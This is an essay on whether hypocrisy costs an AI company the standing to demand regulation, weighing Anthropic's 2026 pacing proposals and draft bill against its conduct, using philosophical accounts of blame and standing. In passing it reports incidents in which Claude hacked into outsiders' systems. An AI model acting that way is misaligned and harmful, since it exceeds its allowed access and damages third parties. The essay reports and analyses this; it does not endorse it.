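# Whether Hypocrisy Costs an AI Company the Standing to Demand Regulation or Only Its Credibility

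## The question, and three things a charge of hypocrisy can attack

Several companies that build the most capable AI models also ask governments to regulate AI. They warn that the technology could do great harm, yet they keep building it, at a pace set largely by competition. Critics call this hypocrisy, which ordinarily means holding others to a norm while exempting oneself without a good reason. People disagree about whether the word fits these companies. Even if it does, a legislator still has to decide whether to vote for the rule a company wants, and a journalist still has to decide how much of the company's warning to believe.

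The dispute sharpened in September 2026. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, and added that this did not mean halting training. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, quickly agreed, as AFP and Reuters reported in The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

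Others questioned Amodei's right to say so. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, replied on social media that companies worried about the pace should simply slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". The Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) quoted Sacks with approval and added that Americans would not tolerate a phony. Kampmark's *Counterfeit righteousness* (2026) asked why the people now giving the warning had developed the technology at all.

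### Merits, credibility and standing

"Who is he to say so?" can express any of three complaints, and people who make one often think they have also made the others. The first is about the merits, or whether the argument for a rule is sound regardless of who makes it. The second is about credibility, or how much reason a speaker's word gives us to believe something. The third is about standing, the moral right to blame someone or make a demand of them, which a speaker can lack even when what they say is true.

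A mother who smokes a pack a day tells her fifteen-year-old son not to smoke, and he answers that she smokes herself. What has he shown?

The boy's answer shows almost nothing about the merits of the warning, because tobacco does the same damage to his lungs whoever warns him about it. His answer is a tu quoque (Latin for "you too"), a reply that answers a criticism or proposal by pointing to the speaker's own conduct. *Tu Quoque?* (2002), a paper on argumentation theory, describes a similar case in which A tells B to be less lazy about exercise, and B answers that A must be talking nonsense because A takes no exercise either. B's conclusion does not follow, and neither does the boy's if he infers that cigarettes are safe.

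The boy may have a point about her credibility. What people do is some evidence of what they believe, so her smoking is some evidence that she doesn't believe cigarettes kill. But the evidence is weak, because addiction explains her smoking at least as well as disbelief does, and she knows better than most people how hard it is to stop. Her credibility also matters less if the boy doesn't depend on her word. If he can read the medical research himself, he doesn't need to rely on her at all.

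Whether he can complain about her standing depends on what she is doing when she speaks. If she is telling him a fact about lungs, he has little to object to. But if she catches him with a cigarette, calls him weak and irresponsible, and demands an apology, he may feel she is not the one to tell him off. He can feel this even if he accepts everything she says about tobacco and trusts her completely on the subject.

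With small changes to the parent, each of these can fail while the other two survive. If the mother is a lung specialist who smokes, her argument is sound and she is a highly credible source on the subject, but her scolding grates as much as before. Suppose instead that the parent is a father who has never smoked but has spent years warning his son that chewing gum knots the stomach and that reading in dim light makes people blind. He has every right to tell the boy off, and he happens to be right about cigarettes, but his saying so gives the boy little reason to believe it. A careful and truthful father might for once misread an article and forbid his son to visit a friend whose parents smoked in the house ten years ago. He has the standing to object and is normally credible, but his argument for this rule is bad.

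The replies to Amodei can be sorted in the same way, although single critics often made several kinds at once. Sacks said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". That is an attack on the merits, and it would be just as strong or weak if the warning had come from someone who had never worked in the industry. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) attributes to Sacks another argument on the merits, that AI companies should be disciplined by liability for defective products and not by a government approval regime. When Sacks went on to deny that the companies' motive was purely altruistic, he was attacking their credibility. A company that faces enormous damages if its product enables a cyberattack has a business reason to slow down. A listener who knows this will be more cautious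 about the company's talk of conscience, but the motive doesn't settle whether slowing down is a good idea.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei means what he says but observes that he is "not worried enough to delay going public". This remark also concerns credibility, but it is about how strong Amodei's worry is, not whether it exists. Most of Karpf's argument is about the merits of Amodei's proposal, although the subtitle, "Not Dario Amodei", looks like a challenge to his standing. Amodei had proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Karpf replies that, without a government to enforce the arrangement, the companies will end up hiring the evaluators or outclassing them, a defect the scheme would have no matter who proposed it.

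Calling Amodei a "phony", by contrast, is not an objection to the scheme. It may lower his credibility if it means that he does not believe his own warning. But mostly it expresses the thought that someone in his position has no right to lecture anyone, and we need a theory of standing to judge whether that is right.

### Cohen on the right to condemn

Much recent philosophy on the subject starts from *Casting the First Stone* (2006) by G. A. Cohen, a political philosopher at Oxford. The paper was provoked by a radio remark in May 2003, when Zvi Shtauber, then Israel's ambassador to the United Kingdom, told the BBC that no grievance could justify deliberately targeting innocent civilians. It troubled Cohen to hear this condemnation from Shtauber, and he wanted to know whether that reaction was coherent. He did not set out to refute the principle itself.

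Cohen began with three ways to blunt a condemnation. The person condemned can deny that she did the thing, admit it and offer a justification or at least an excuse, or leave both questions alone and challenge her critic's right to condemn her. Suppose one AI company condemns another for releasing a dangerous model. The accused company's chief executive might say that no release took place, that tests had shown the model to be safe, or that the accuser released one just like it in the spring. Only the first two replies answer the accusation; the third challenges the accuser's right to make it. *Why Does Possessing Standing to Blame Matter?* (Yaure, 2025) quotes Cohen's remark that such a challenge works "without confronting the content of her critic's judgment".

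Cohen explains why a charge of hypocrisy can work by distinguishing condemning something from stating a moral belief about it. Anyone may believe that an act was wrong and say so if asked, and the believer's own record doesn't affect whether the belief is true. A critic who condemns the act also takes the position of a judge towards the person who did it, and the accused can refuse to recognise that position without disputing the belief. Cohen (2007) applied the distinction to his own case in the abstract to a Spanish journal's version of the essay, where he held that a person can coherently think that no one can justify terrorism and still find some people's condemnations of it repugnant.

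A compromised critic may therefore be speaking the truth, as Cohen insisted. A person who replies "look who's talking" neither shows that she did nothing wrong nor concedes that she did, so bystanders who want to settle the question must look elsewhere. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine takes a similar view of "whataboutism", the habit of meeting every criticism with a counter-accusation. It is fair to call a liar hypocritical for blaming another liar, but the hypocrisy has no bearing on whether the other's lie was objectionable. Fritz and Miller, in *A Deeper Understanding of Moral Standing*, give the example of Tom Buchanan in *The Great Gatsby*, who berates Gatsby for an affair with Tom's wife while carrying on an unapologetic affair of his own. Gatsby may well deserve blame, even if Tom is an odd person to deliver it.

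Cohen named two grounds for challenging a critic's right to condemn. The critic may have done something similar or worse, or may share responsibility for the act being condemned. The second ground is complicity, which raises separate problems. Cohen called the first, the "look who's talking" reply, a tu quoque. That label can mislead because logic textbooks usually treat tu quoque as a fallacy. The smoker's son commits the fallacy if he concludes that cigarettes are harmless, but not if he concludes that his mother should stop using a scolding tone.

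Cohen also conceded that someone without standing may sometimes still be right to condemn, a point that people who quote him against hypocrites tend to omit. If the smoking mother's fury is the only thing that will keep her son off cigarettes, she has a strong reason to be furious, even if he can fairly reply that she smokes too. Fritz and Miller hold a similar view in earlier work, where they treat a lack of standing as a weighty reason against blaming someone, but one consideration among several. A stricter view, which the philosopher Macalester Bell calls the standard account, holds that blame from a person without standing is simply inappropriate. Yaure counts Cohen among its supporters, but Cohen's concession fits poorly with that account unless "inappropriate" means a real fault that better reasons can outweigh.

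Yaure doubts that standing is a separate matter. In a comparison he borrows, the accuracy of blame corresponds to a court's verdict, its proportionality to the sentence, and the blamer's standing to the court's jurisdiction. He argues that standing matters only as a clue to the other two. In one example, a mother blames her daughter for taking a year off university to travel, though she did the same at that age. By replying "you did it too", the daughter is asking whether there was anything wrong with it. In another, a woman and her partner agree to give up smoking. She breaks the agreement without remorse, but when he breaks it too, she demands a deeply remorseful apology. If he calls her a hypocrite, on Yaure's reading he is objecting to the size of her demand. She could ask for less, admit that she does not regret her own lapse, and still hold him to his promise.

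To test the idea, Yaure supposes that the blame is accurate and proportionate, and asks what a charge of hypocrisy could add. In his example, a passenger who admits that he drives dangerously himself is riding with a friend. The friend takes a corner so fast that the car nearly hits the barrier, and the passenger tells the friend to slow down. "You're one to talk" seems a very weak reply.

The example may be persuasive because the passenger is about to be hurt, and people in danger may protest whatever their own habits are. If the car arrives safely and the passenger spends the evening reproaching the driver for recklessness, the retort sounds apt again. Yaure's answer is that someone who feels no remorse for his own worse driving cannot consistently think that a single bad corner deserves so much indignation. That may be right, but the inconsistency is in the passenger, and a defender of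 standing will say that the word "standing" was meant to describe that. Both sides can agree that hypocrisy is often easier to establish than wrongdoing. When people cannot settle whether an act was wrong, they can still notice that the accuser does the same thing, and treat that as a reason to examine the accusation more closely. Yaure worries that talk of standing leads people to focus on the accuser and never examine the accusation.

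### How clean a critic must be

Almost everyone has done something wrong, so a theory of standing needs a threshold for how much wrongdoing is too much. Two sayings from the Gospels shape how people talk about this, and they set different standards.

Cohen's title comes from John's Gospel. A crowd is ready to stone a woman caught in adultery, and Jesus invites whoever is without sin to throw first. According to the reading in The Tablet (2022), only the sinless are in a position to censure others, and they are the least likely to want to. Any sin disqualifies an accuser, whether or not it resembles the woman's, and the story offers the accusers no way to requalify that day. Applied as a general rule, this standard would end blame among human beings, silencing AI companies, their critics in the press and every legislator.

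The saying about the mote and the beam, in Matthew 7, is more lenient. A man offers to take a speck out of his brother's eye while he has a plank in his own. According to the publisher's description on Aarhus University's page for *The Beam and the Mote*, a book on hypocritical blame by the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, the lesson is that something is amiss when the blamer's faults are even greater than the other person's. A critic with a smaller fault can pass this test. Cohen's "similar or worse" falls between the two sayings, since an equal fault is enough to disqualify. The disqualification in Matthew is also temporary. In the wording that Laude (2025) quotes, the hypocrite must first remove the beam, "and then shalt thou see clearly" to deal with the mote.

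The reasons behind the sayings also differ. In John, nobody doubts that the accusers have their facts right, so the objection is only to their standing. In Matthew, the man with the beam in his eye is a poor judge of specks because he cannot see past it. This is an objection to his credibility, and it is close to what Yaure thinks every challenge to standing amounts to.

No AI company could pass the test in John, which requires the accuser to be without sin. The test in Matthew requires comparing the accuser's fault with that of the accused. Anthropic voluntarily committed to letting in outside evaluators, which Amodei also wants governments to require of its rivals, but it did not commit to stop training new models. Whether that makes Anthropic's fault the larger one depends on what Amodei was asking the other companies to do.

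## Comparing what a company demands with what it does

A charge of hypocrisy compares what someone says with what they do, and a critic can be wrong about either. Amodei made several separate demands between June and September 2026, which differ in whom they would bind and how much they would slow anyone down. Many people who call him a hypocrite think he simply said that AI companies should stop.

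### What Amodei asked for

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for binding law. Until then, Anthropic had mostly backed transparency rules that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. It had supported three such state laws: SB 53 in California, RAISE in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. Amodei now thought such laws were not enough, and he wanted regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that decides whether an aircraft is fit to fly.

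Under Amodei's proposal, a qualified third party would have to test every model above a certain threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. If a model posed unacceptable risks, the government could block its release. Amodei also wanted security standards to protect models from theft, prompt reporting of incidents, and safeguards against favouritism by officials when deciding which models to block.

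These rules would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals. But they govern which models a company may release, so a company whose models kept passing the tests could build as fast as it liked.

Over the summer, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the US government to help "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's endorsement of the petition in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post in his AI newsletter. OpenAI's official account also supported it, and the economics blog Noahpinion notes that Altman told an interviewer the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

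The September essay turned this into a three-step plan. In the first step, every leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents when it doesn't. Amodei suggested METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as one evaluator. Anthropic had already committed to this step. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, highlights Amodei's request that the companies work with government to make the arrangement formal and permanent.

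In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits on how fast AI may advance unchecked. Amodei warned that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. In the third step, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

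None of these steps requires a company to slow down while its competitors carry on. Amodei even presented it as a merit of coordinated pacing that developers would gain time for safety work without giving up commercial advantage. But elsewhere in the essay he wrote, without making it depend on what competitors do, that building AI too fast "is reckless" and that recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building the next AI, must be pursued "very carefully, if at all". A reader could fairly take those statements as judgments about what any company should do now, even if its competitors don't.

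### What the companies did

Musk said only "Dario is right" and recalled his own earlier warnings, without committing xAI to anything. Altman went a little further, promising to accept similar outside oversight and saying he would have "more to share soon", according to Gulf News. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, adds that Altman had told OpenAI's staff the company was considering slowing down, and that a week earlier it had delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards.

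Anthropic let the evaluators in. It also kept building and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf writes that when the essay appeared, the company was talking about a potential market of $30 trillion, had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was beating OpenAI in the race that Amodei wanted to slow. By late October it had filed the prospectus for the share sale.

Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, made the most complete list of complaints that month. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out his nine points and Amodei's answer. Four of the points concern racing: Anthropic had made deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, had set up a team to design its own chips, was spending heavily on using AI to speed up AI research, and reported that Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks.

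Two more examples concern Anthropic's own safety rules. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were under control. Anthropic had also written a second, weaker framework that set no binding rules for models used only inside the company.

Calvin's remaining points concern how Anthropic talks to the public and to Congress. The company told Congress in a letter that a misconfiguration, rather than misaligned goals, caused the incidents in which Claude hacked into outsiders' systems, and it later backed away from that explanation. It also said that "you can't do safety from second place" and circulated a draft bill that Calvin thought far too weak.

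Amodei replied that the four points about racing described ordinary business that predated his call for pacing, and that the changes to the safety rules gave Anthropic flexibility it needed. He conceded that the company could have handled the letter, the remark and the bill better. In its defense, he said it had pushed for SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, and for a stronger version than the one that passed. He also said it had put strict safeguards against biological weapons on its models, held back a powerful model called Mythos, and refused to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sacrificed a good deal by doing these things, but thinks that in several cases other considerations compelled it to act.

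Nobody in this exchange denied that Anthropic races. Amodei argued that it should, because a careful company can raise standards across the industry far more effectively when it is in the lead. Zarkesh (2026), a less friendly witness, describes the same strategy in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, written after nearly two years at the company. Zarkesh recalls that Anthropic at first doubted whether it should do capabilities research at all, later aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable. Zarkesh thinks well of the motives, but argues that people who believe their company is the most likely to do good will find altruistic reasons to keep it ahead, and will set a very high bar for any decision that might put it behind.

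### The draft bill

The bill on Calvin's list leaked to the press in October. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that a few congressional offices had wanted to see the June proposals as legislation, and that the draft did not include everything the company hoped would become law. He defended the bill term by term, and Mowshowitz (2026) answered each point in order in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

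Cimino and Mowshowitz disagreed first about preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. The draft would have overridden some of the states' AI safety law. Cimino said Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should preempt state law only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. He added that the draft left alone state laws on child protection, whistleblowers and liability, and promised to make it clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut a model down. Mowshowitz replied that the draft contained no very strong standard to justify preemption. In his later post, he judged the bill not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would override.

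They also disagreed about blocking models. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a dangerous model if an independent evaluator's assessment supported the request. Cimino compared this to how courts deal with urgent hazards in workplaces and chemical plants. He thought a court should apply a meaningful standard, but not one so high that nobody ever used the power.

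Mowshowitz objected that some mistakes with AI cannot be undone, so the government has to be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. He pointed out that even in an ordinary workplace emergency, officials can get a temporary order without giving the other side notice. He added that the company would choose the evaluator, who might be the government's only source of information inside the company. He thought the government had, in practice, already used such a power against Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models, in an improvised way that did lasting damage abroad. He would have preferred a formal procedure with a quick appeal.

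There was less to argue about regarding how serious a danger must be to count under the law. Cimino said that Anthropic had taken this threshold from California law and that it was probably time to look at it again.

The draft gave the government less power than the June essay had suggested. Amodei had drawn a comparison with aviation, where the manufacturer has to prove its case to the regulator and have an airliner certified before it can carry passengers. Under the draft, the government would have to prove its case in court. Still, Amodei had also asked in June for protection against arbitrary decisions, and requiring the government to go before a judge is an ordinary way to provide it.

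The bill included none of the September proposals on pacing. Cimino said they were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become policy language. That is plausible, since nobody has legislated limits on the rate of progress before. Mowshowitz was not persuaded, because a company that circulates a bill shows Congress what it would settle for, and Anthropic was still circulating this one in September, the same month as the essay.

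### When a mismatch is hypocrisy

Anthropic's actions have plainly not always matched what its leaders said. Whether this amounts to hypocrisy depends on conditions that Aikin (2008) works out through small examples in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*.

A charge of hypocrisy holds only if the speaker is in circumstances similar to those his advice is about. Suppose a father sends his small child to bed at half past seven, and the child protests that Daddy stays up much later. Small children need more sleep than adults, so the father has not exempted himself from a rule that covers them both.

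The conduct must also be regular. Someone who believes that eating meat is wrong but gives in once at a great barbecue restaurant has been weak. If she eats there every week, we begin to doubt that she believes it.

The conduct must also be close in time to the words. Suppose a man argues that God does not exist, and a listener objects that he used to be an altar boy. If that was thirty years ago, when he was a child in a religious household, he has simply changed his mind.

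Aikin adds that a hypocrite has to pretend to something, usually by presenting himself as a model of what he recommends. Anthropic fits this description better than most companies. Amodei calls its strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows the industry how to build AI responsibly and other companies follow.

Anthropic's racing is certainly regular, since its chief executive defends it as a long-standing strategy, and it is also close enough in time. Amodei answers that the computing deals came before his call for pacing. This resembles the altar boy's defence, but the altar boy no longer serves at Mass, while Anthropic did not cancel the deals when Amodei wrote the essay and will train later models on the computers they pay for. His stronger defence is that his views changed. In 2023 he thought that pausing made little sense because the models were too weak for anyone to learn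 much about their dangers, and nobody should hold him to the implications of that view in 2026.

Most of the dispute is about the remaining condition, similar circumstances. Aikin's best-known example for it is a train robbery. The passengers will overpower the robber if they all rush him together, but he will shoot anyone who tries it alone. One passenger says that everyone should rush the robber, then stays in his seat. Aikin holds that he is not a hypocrite, because he recommended acting together and the others have not got up.

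Aikin uses the example to defend Al Gore, the former US vice president, whom critics mocked for flying around the world to warn about carbon emissions. The example seems to fit Amodei at least as well. If Anthropic slowed down alone, its rivals could overtake it, and the world would face much the same danger with a less careful company in the lead. When Sacks told worried companies simply to slow down, he was in effect telling the passenger to get up.

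Aikin even thinks that such a charge can rebound on the person who makes it, which he calls "tu quoque judo". If Gore, with every motive and all the money he needs, cannot live without burning fuel, that is evidence of how much governments have left undone. Amodei could similarly argue that if a company founded on caution feels it has to race, voluntary restraint will not work and regulation is necessary. Zarkesh's letter could almost serve as evidence for that argument.

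But the comparison has limits, because the passenger who gets up alone will be shot, whereas a company that slows down alone will lose customers and investors. Amodei wrote that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Lost revenue is a weak excuse for not slowing down when the danger is that large, so his defence has to rest on the claim that slowing down alone would achieve nothing. That is harder to believe of the leading company than of one further behind, because the others are moving fast partly to catch up with the leader. Amodei would reply that a leader that slows down loses its influence over the others. That may be true, but the voluntary measures he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) on 30 November suggest that Anthropic had some room to act alone.

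The passenger also has duties that he can carry out from his seat. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) says he is not confident what the right course is for someone who thinks he can build a dangerous technology more safely than his competitors. He is confident that anyone who takes on that job must also do everything in his power to change the circumstances that seem to require it. By this standard, a passenger may be excused for not charging the robber alone, but not for failing to whisper to the people in the next row, or for telling them that the robber is probably harmless.

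So the train robbery does not excuse everything on Calvin's list. Anthropic did not need its rivals' cooperation to give Congress an accurate account of what Claude had done, or to circulate a stronger bill.

### Breaking a rule, escaping it, opposing it

During a drought, a man calls for a ban on garden hoses and waters his lawn the same evening. His neighbour, who grows roses, also calls for the ban but wants an exception for roses. A woman speaks in favour of the ban at a public meeting and afterwards writes to the council against it. People would call all three hypocrites, but they have done different things. The man with the lawn may sincerely want the ban and would obey it if it came. The rose grower wants a ban for other people, and the woman does not want one.

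There is some evidence that Anthropic resembles the man with the lawn, though less than its critics suppose. It was the first company to adopt the evaluators that it wants the law to require for all companies. It also asked for limits on speed that all companies would accept together, and it can't have broken that agreement because none exists. The charge of hypocrisy has more force against Amodei's unconditional statements. If companies should pursue recursive self-improvement very carefully or not at all, then a company whose AI leads a quarter of its own development tasks has to show that it is being very careful.

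The weakened safety policy is the most awkward item. Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop if it could not show that the risks were under control, while asking for a law that would enforce something close to that promise. Amodei defends the change as flexibility. In June he had explained that fixed lists of requirements can lead a company to spend 95% of its compliance effort on things that matter little. But he also acknowledged there that laws are much harder to change than voluntary rules, so an argument from flexibility counts against the law even more than against the promise. A better defence would be that a promise to stop binds only one company while a law stops everyone, as in the train robbery.

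Nothing in the record shows Anthropic seeking an exemption from the rules it demands for others. The rules it proposed would cover its own models, and preemption would release every developer from the same state laws. Karpf makes a related accusation, that Amodei favours only the sort of regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage. He points out that Amodei wants the government to require the whole industry to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Anthropic would benefit from such a rule, but it would also have to obey it. Its competitors have reason to be suspicious, though the public may be better off if models that skip this testing are dangerous.

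The leaked bill is the closest Anthropic comes to acting like the woman who wrote to the council, but she opposed the ban outright, while Anthropic privately asked Congress for a weaker version of what its chief executive had asked for in public. Cimino's explanation is partly convincing, since some members of Congress will not vote for any AI law unless it limits regulation somewhere, and a company that wants a law has to deal with them. If Anthropic had privately lobbied to remove tougher provisions from somebody else's bill, that would be stronger evidence of double-dealing. Amodei had what he calls mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks, but he explained them in two public letters, which anyone could compare with his other statements.

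There is less evidence about the other companies. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI stopped supporting export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips to China, while Anthropic continued to support them. A legislator should ask OpenAI to explain the reversal. But openly dropping a position is different from privately opposing what the company publicly asks for, and export controls are a separate issue from the outside oversight that Altman promised in September.

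### What the critics are attacking

Comparing the demands with the conduct makes it easier to see what each critic objects to. Mowshowitz objects mostly to the merits of the draft bill. He thinks it would not stop a dangerous model in time, and that objection does not depend on who wrote it. When he adds that Anthropic appears to be putting its business interests first, he is attacking its credibility, but he does not deny its right to ask for a law. His main complaint is that it asked for too little.

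Karpf also attacks both. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned", so the public cannot rely on the industry to restrain itself. He expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way, which is a reason to trust its promises less. None of this denies Amodei's right to ask for rules. A brewery, for example, can say that the licensing laws are too lax even if we refuse to let it write them.

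Soares is mainly concerned with candour. When the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, Amodei, by Soares's account, changed the subject, and came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". If that is his real view, his warnings sound overstated, and if it isn't, he was not being frank with viewers. Either way, his credibility suffers. Soares also holds that a company that races has a greater duty than anyone else to press for a change in the circumstances. Demanding regulation is one obvious way to do that, so his view on standing is close to the opposite of the usual charge of hypocrisy.

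A statement that several prominent figures signed in November also attacks Anthropic's credibility, though its opening reads like a plain accusation of hypocrisy. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) quotes that opening, which says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". The Center, a research and advocacy organisation, released the statement just before the share sale and described its target as Anthropic's "safety" branding. It was telling investors and the public not to take the company's word about how careful it is.

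The Washington Free Beacon makes the main attack on Amodei's standing. Its word "phony" implies that he may not ask others for restraint until he has shown it himself. This complaint is strongest against his unconditional remarks about recklessness. It is much weaker against his request for limits that would bind every company at once, because he never claimed that a company ought to accept those limits alone.

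## Why hypocrisy is thought to remove the standing to blame

Anyone who dismisses Amodei as a phony assumes that a hypocrite has no right to reproach others. Philosophers call this assumption the nonhypocrisy condition. It holds that a person has standing to blame others for breaking a norm only if she is not hypocritical about that norm. It is surprisingly hard to explain why this should be true, though many people find it obvious.

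Fritz and Miller's *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame* describes two people, Jeff and Kate, who each cheat on the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools, and get high scores. Each learns that the other cheated. When Jeff reproaches Kate, she replies that he did the same thing, so who is he to blame her? Her reply seems fair, even though she has no excuse and Jeff has his facts right.

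To blame Kate, Jeff has to judge that she did wrong and also feel something towards her, such as indignation, which he may express or keep to himself. Fritz and Miller think that a hypocrite loses the right to blame in either way, though they do not claim that only hypocrisy can remove it. Kate's exam might also be none of Jeff's business, but Todd (2019), in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*, treats that as a different complaint. A stranger who has no business scolding Kate may still disapprove of her in silence, but Todd thinks Jeff is not entitled even to silent disapproval.

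### What makes Jeff a hypocrite

Having cheated does not by itself make Jeff a hypocrite. If he were ashamed of what he did and said so, Kate's reply would lose most of its force. Never having blamed himself is not enough either. Fritz and Miller describe Laura, who once made a rude remark to a colleague, thought nothing of it and forgot it. She has since become considerate, and would be sorry if anyone reminded her of the remark. She is not a hypocrite if she now reproaches someone for rudeness.

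They conclude that hypocrisy depends on how a person is disposed to react. Jeff is a hypocrite if he is guilty of cheating and has a "differential blaming disposition", meaning that he is disposed to blame others for cheating but not himself, and has no reason that justifies the difference. He can be a hypocrite even if he knows that he cheated and chooses to ignore it when he blames Kate.

Aikin made regular and recent misconduct a condition of hypocrisy, but Fritz and Miller treat it only as evidence of the disposition. On their view, Jeff is a hypocrite if he cheated once, twenty years ago, and would still excuse himself, while a woman who keeps lying out of weakness and feels awful each time is not. Even if Jeff had cheated on only one question of a spelling quiz, he could be a hypocrite for blaming Kate for cheating on the LSAT. This is stricter than the saying about the mote and the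 beam, under which a critic with the smaller fault may still blame.

### The moral equality account

According to the moral equality account, hypocrites lose standing because they reject the equality of persons on which the right to blame rests. R. Jay Wallace gave an influential version in 2010, which Todd quotes at length. Wallace argues that blame harms our interest in avoiding other people's disapproval, an interest that morality protects as long as we behave decently. Kate and Jeff both gave up this protection when they cheated. If Jeff blames Kate and refuses to examine his own conduct, he acts as if he were still protected, and so treats his interest in escaping disapproval as more important than hers. Wallace concludes that anyone who blames another person commits himself to scrutinising his own conduct, and owes that scrutiny to the person he blames.

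This fits an open reproach better than silent indignation. If Jeff says nothing, Kate suffers no disapproval, so it is hard to see which of her interests he has slighted. Todd adds that people can be hypocritical about fictional characters. A habitual shoplifter who is indignant about the shoplifting in the film *Trainspotting* seems out of line, although nobody can owe anything to a fictional character.

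Todd also doubts that blaming someone always brings a duty to examine yourself. Suppose a friend promises to collect you from the airport and, without any excuse, doesn't turn up. You are annoyed, and it never occurs to you to review your own record of keeping promises. If you are generally reliable, you have done nothing wrong, so the duty can't arise every time someone blames. But if it is only a general duty to examine ourselves now and then, Jeff may have fulfilled it last week and still be a hypocrite today.

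Fritz and Miller keep Wallace's idea of equality but connect it directly to the right to blame. Applied to Jeff, their argument has six steps:

1. If Jeff is hypocritical about cheating, he has a differential blaming disposition about cheating. This follows from their definition of hypocrisy.
2. If he has that disposition, he rejects the impartiality of morality where cheating is concerned. Moral norms tell us whom to blame as well as how to act, and Jeff is unwilling to let them apply to him as they apply to Kate. He may never have noticed this about himself, because the rejection can be implicit.
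3. If he rejects the impartiality of morality, he rejects the equality of persons. Equality implies impartiality, and nobody can consistently accept equality while denying what it implies.
4. If he rejects the equality of persons, he rejects the ground of his own right to blame Kate. Everyone has this right equally, and the best explanation is that everyone is equally a person.
5. If he rejects the ground of the right, he forfeits the right, even though he would like to keep it.
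6. So if Jeff is hypocritical about cheating, he forfeits the right to blame Kate for it.

The argument depends heavily on where the right to blame comes from. Fritz and Miller (2019), in *The Unique Badness of Hypocritical Blame*, consider two other possible sources, good character and a special relationship such as friendship. Neither is needed for the right to blame. When a fire cut the power at a Brooklyn detention centre in January 2019, and the warden left the prisoners in the bitter cold for a week, even the guilty ones had a right to be angry. And if a stranger shoves you aside in the street, you may blame him, though your only relationship with him is that you are both persons.

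Fritz and Miller defend forfeiture with the example of a son who disowns his parents and returns years later to claim his inheritance. His claim rested on a relationship he has rejected, so he has lost the claim. Some rights survive this kind of rejection; a man who denies that people are equal, for instance, still has a right to respect. But Fritz and Miller hold that the right to blame can be lost this way.

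The comparison with the son is weaker than it looks. The son ended the relationship that supported his claim when he left, but Jeff remains a person and Kate's equal whatever he implicitly thinks. Fritz and Miller themselves insist that the right to blame rests on equality and not on anyone's recognition of it. They therefore need a general principle that people forfeit a right by rejecting its basis, and a reader who doubts that hypocrites lose the right to blame will probably doubt that principle too.

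### Pettiness, arrogance and favouritism

Macalester Bell has pointed out that people can be mean, petty or arrogant when they blame each other. We think badly of them for it without concluding that they had no right to blame. An argument that hypocrites lose that right must therefore explain how hypocrisy differs from these other faults, and not just show that it is a vice. Fritz and Miller think Wallace's account shows little more than that it is a vice.

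Their own answer is that arrogant people need not make exceptions for themselves, as hypocrites do, so only hypocrisy undermines the basis of the right to blame. Imagine a candidate who has never cheated and is arrogant about it. He looks down on Kate for cheating, but he would blame himself just as harshly if he cheated.

Bell also observes that we can learn from a hypocrite's blame, just as we can from a saint's. Fritz and Miller reply that this shows only that the blame has value, not that the hypocrite has a right to blame. That seems correct, since a trespasser who weeds the garden does some good but still has no right to be there.

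Their answer works for arrogance that comes with a clean record. But some arrogant people think that others count for less, and they seem to reject equality more openly than Jeff does. To be consistent, Fritz and Miller would have to say that these people lose standing too. They already accept something close to this in their example of Olivia, who is besotted with Paige and blames herself and everyone else for lying, but never Paige. They hold that Olivia has lost the right to blame anybody for lying.

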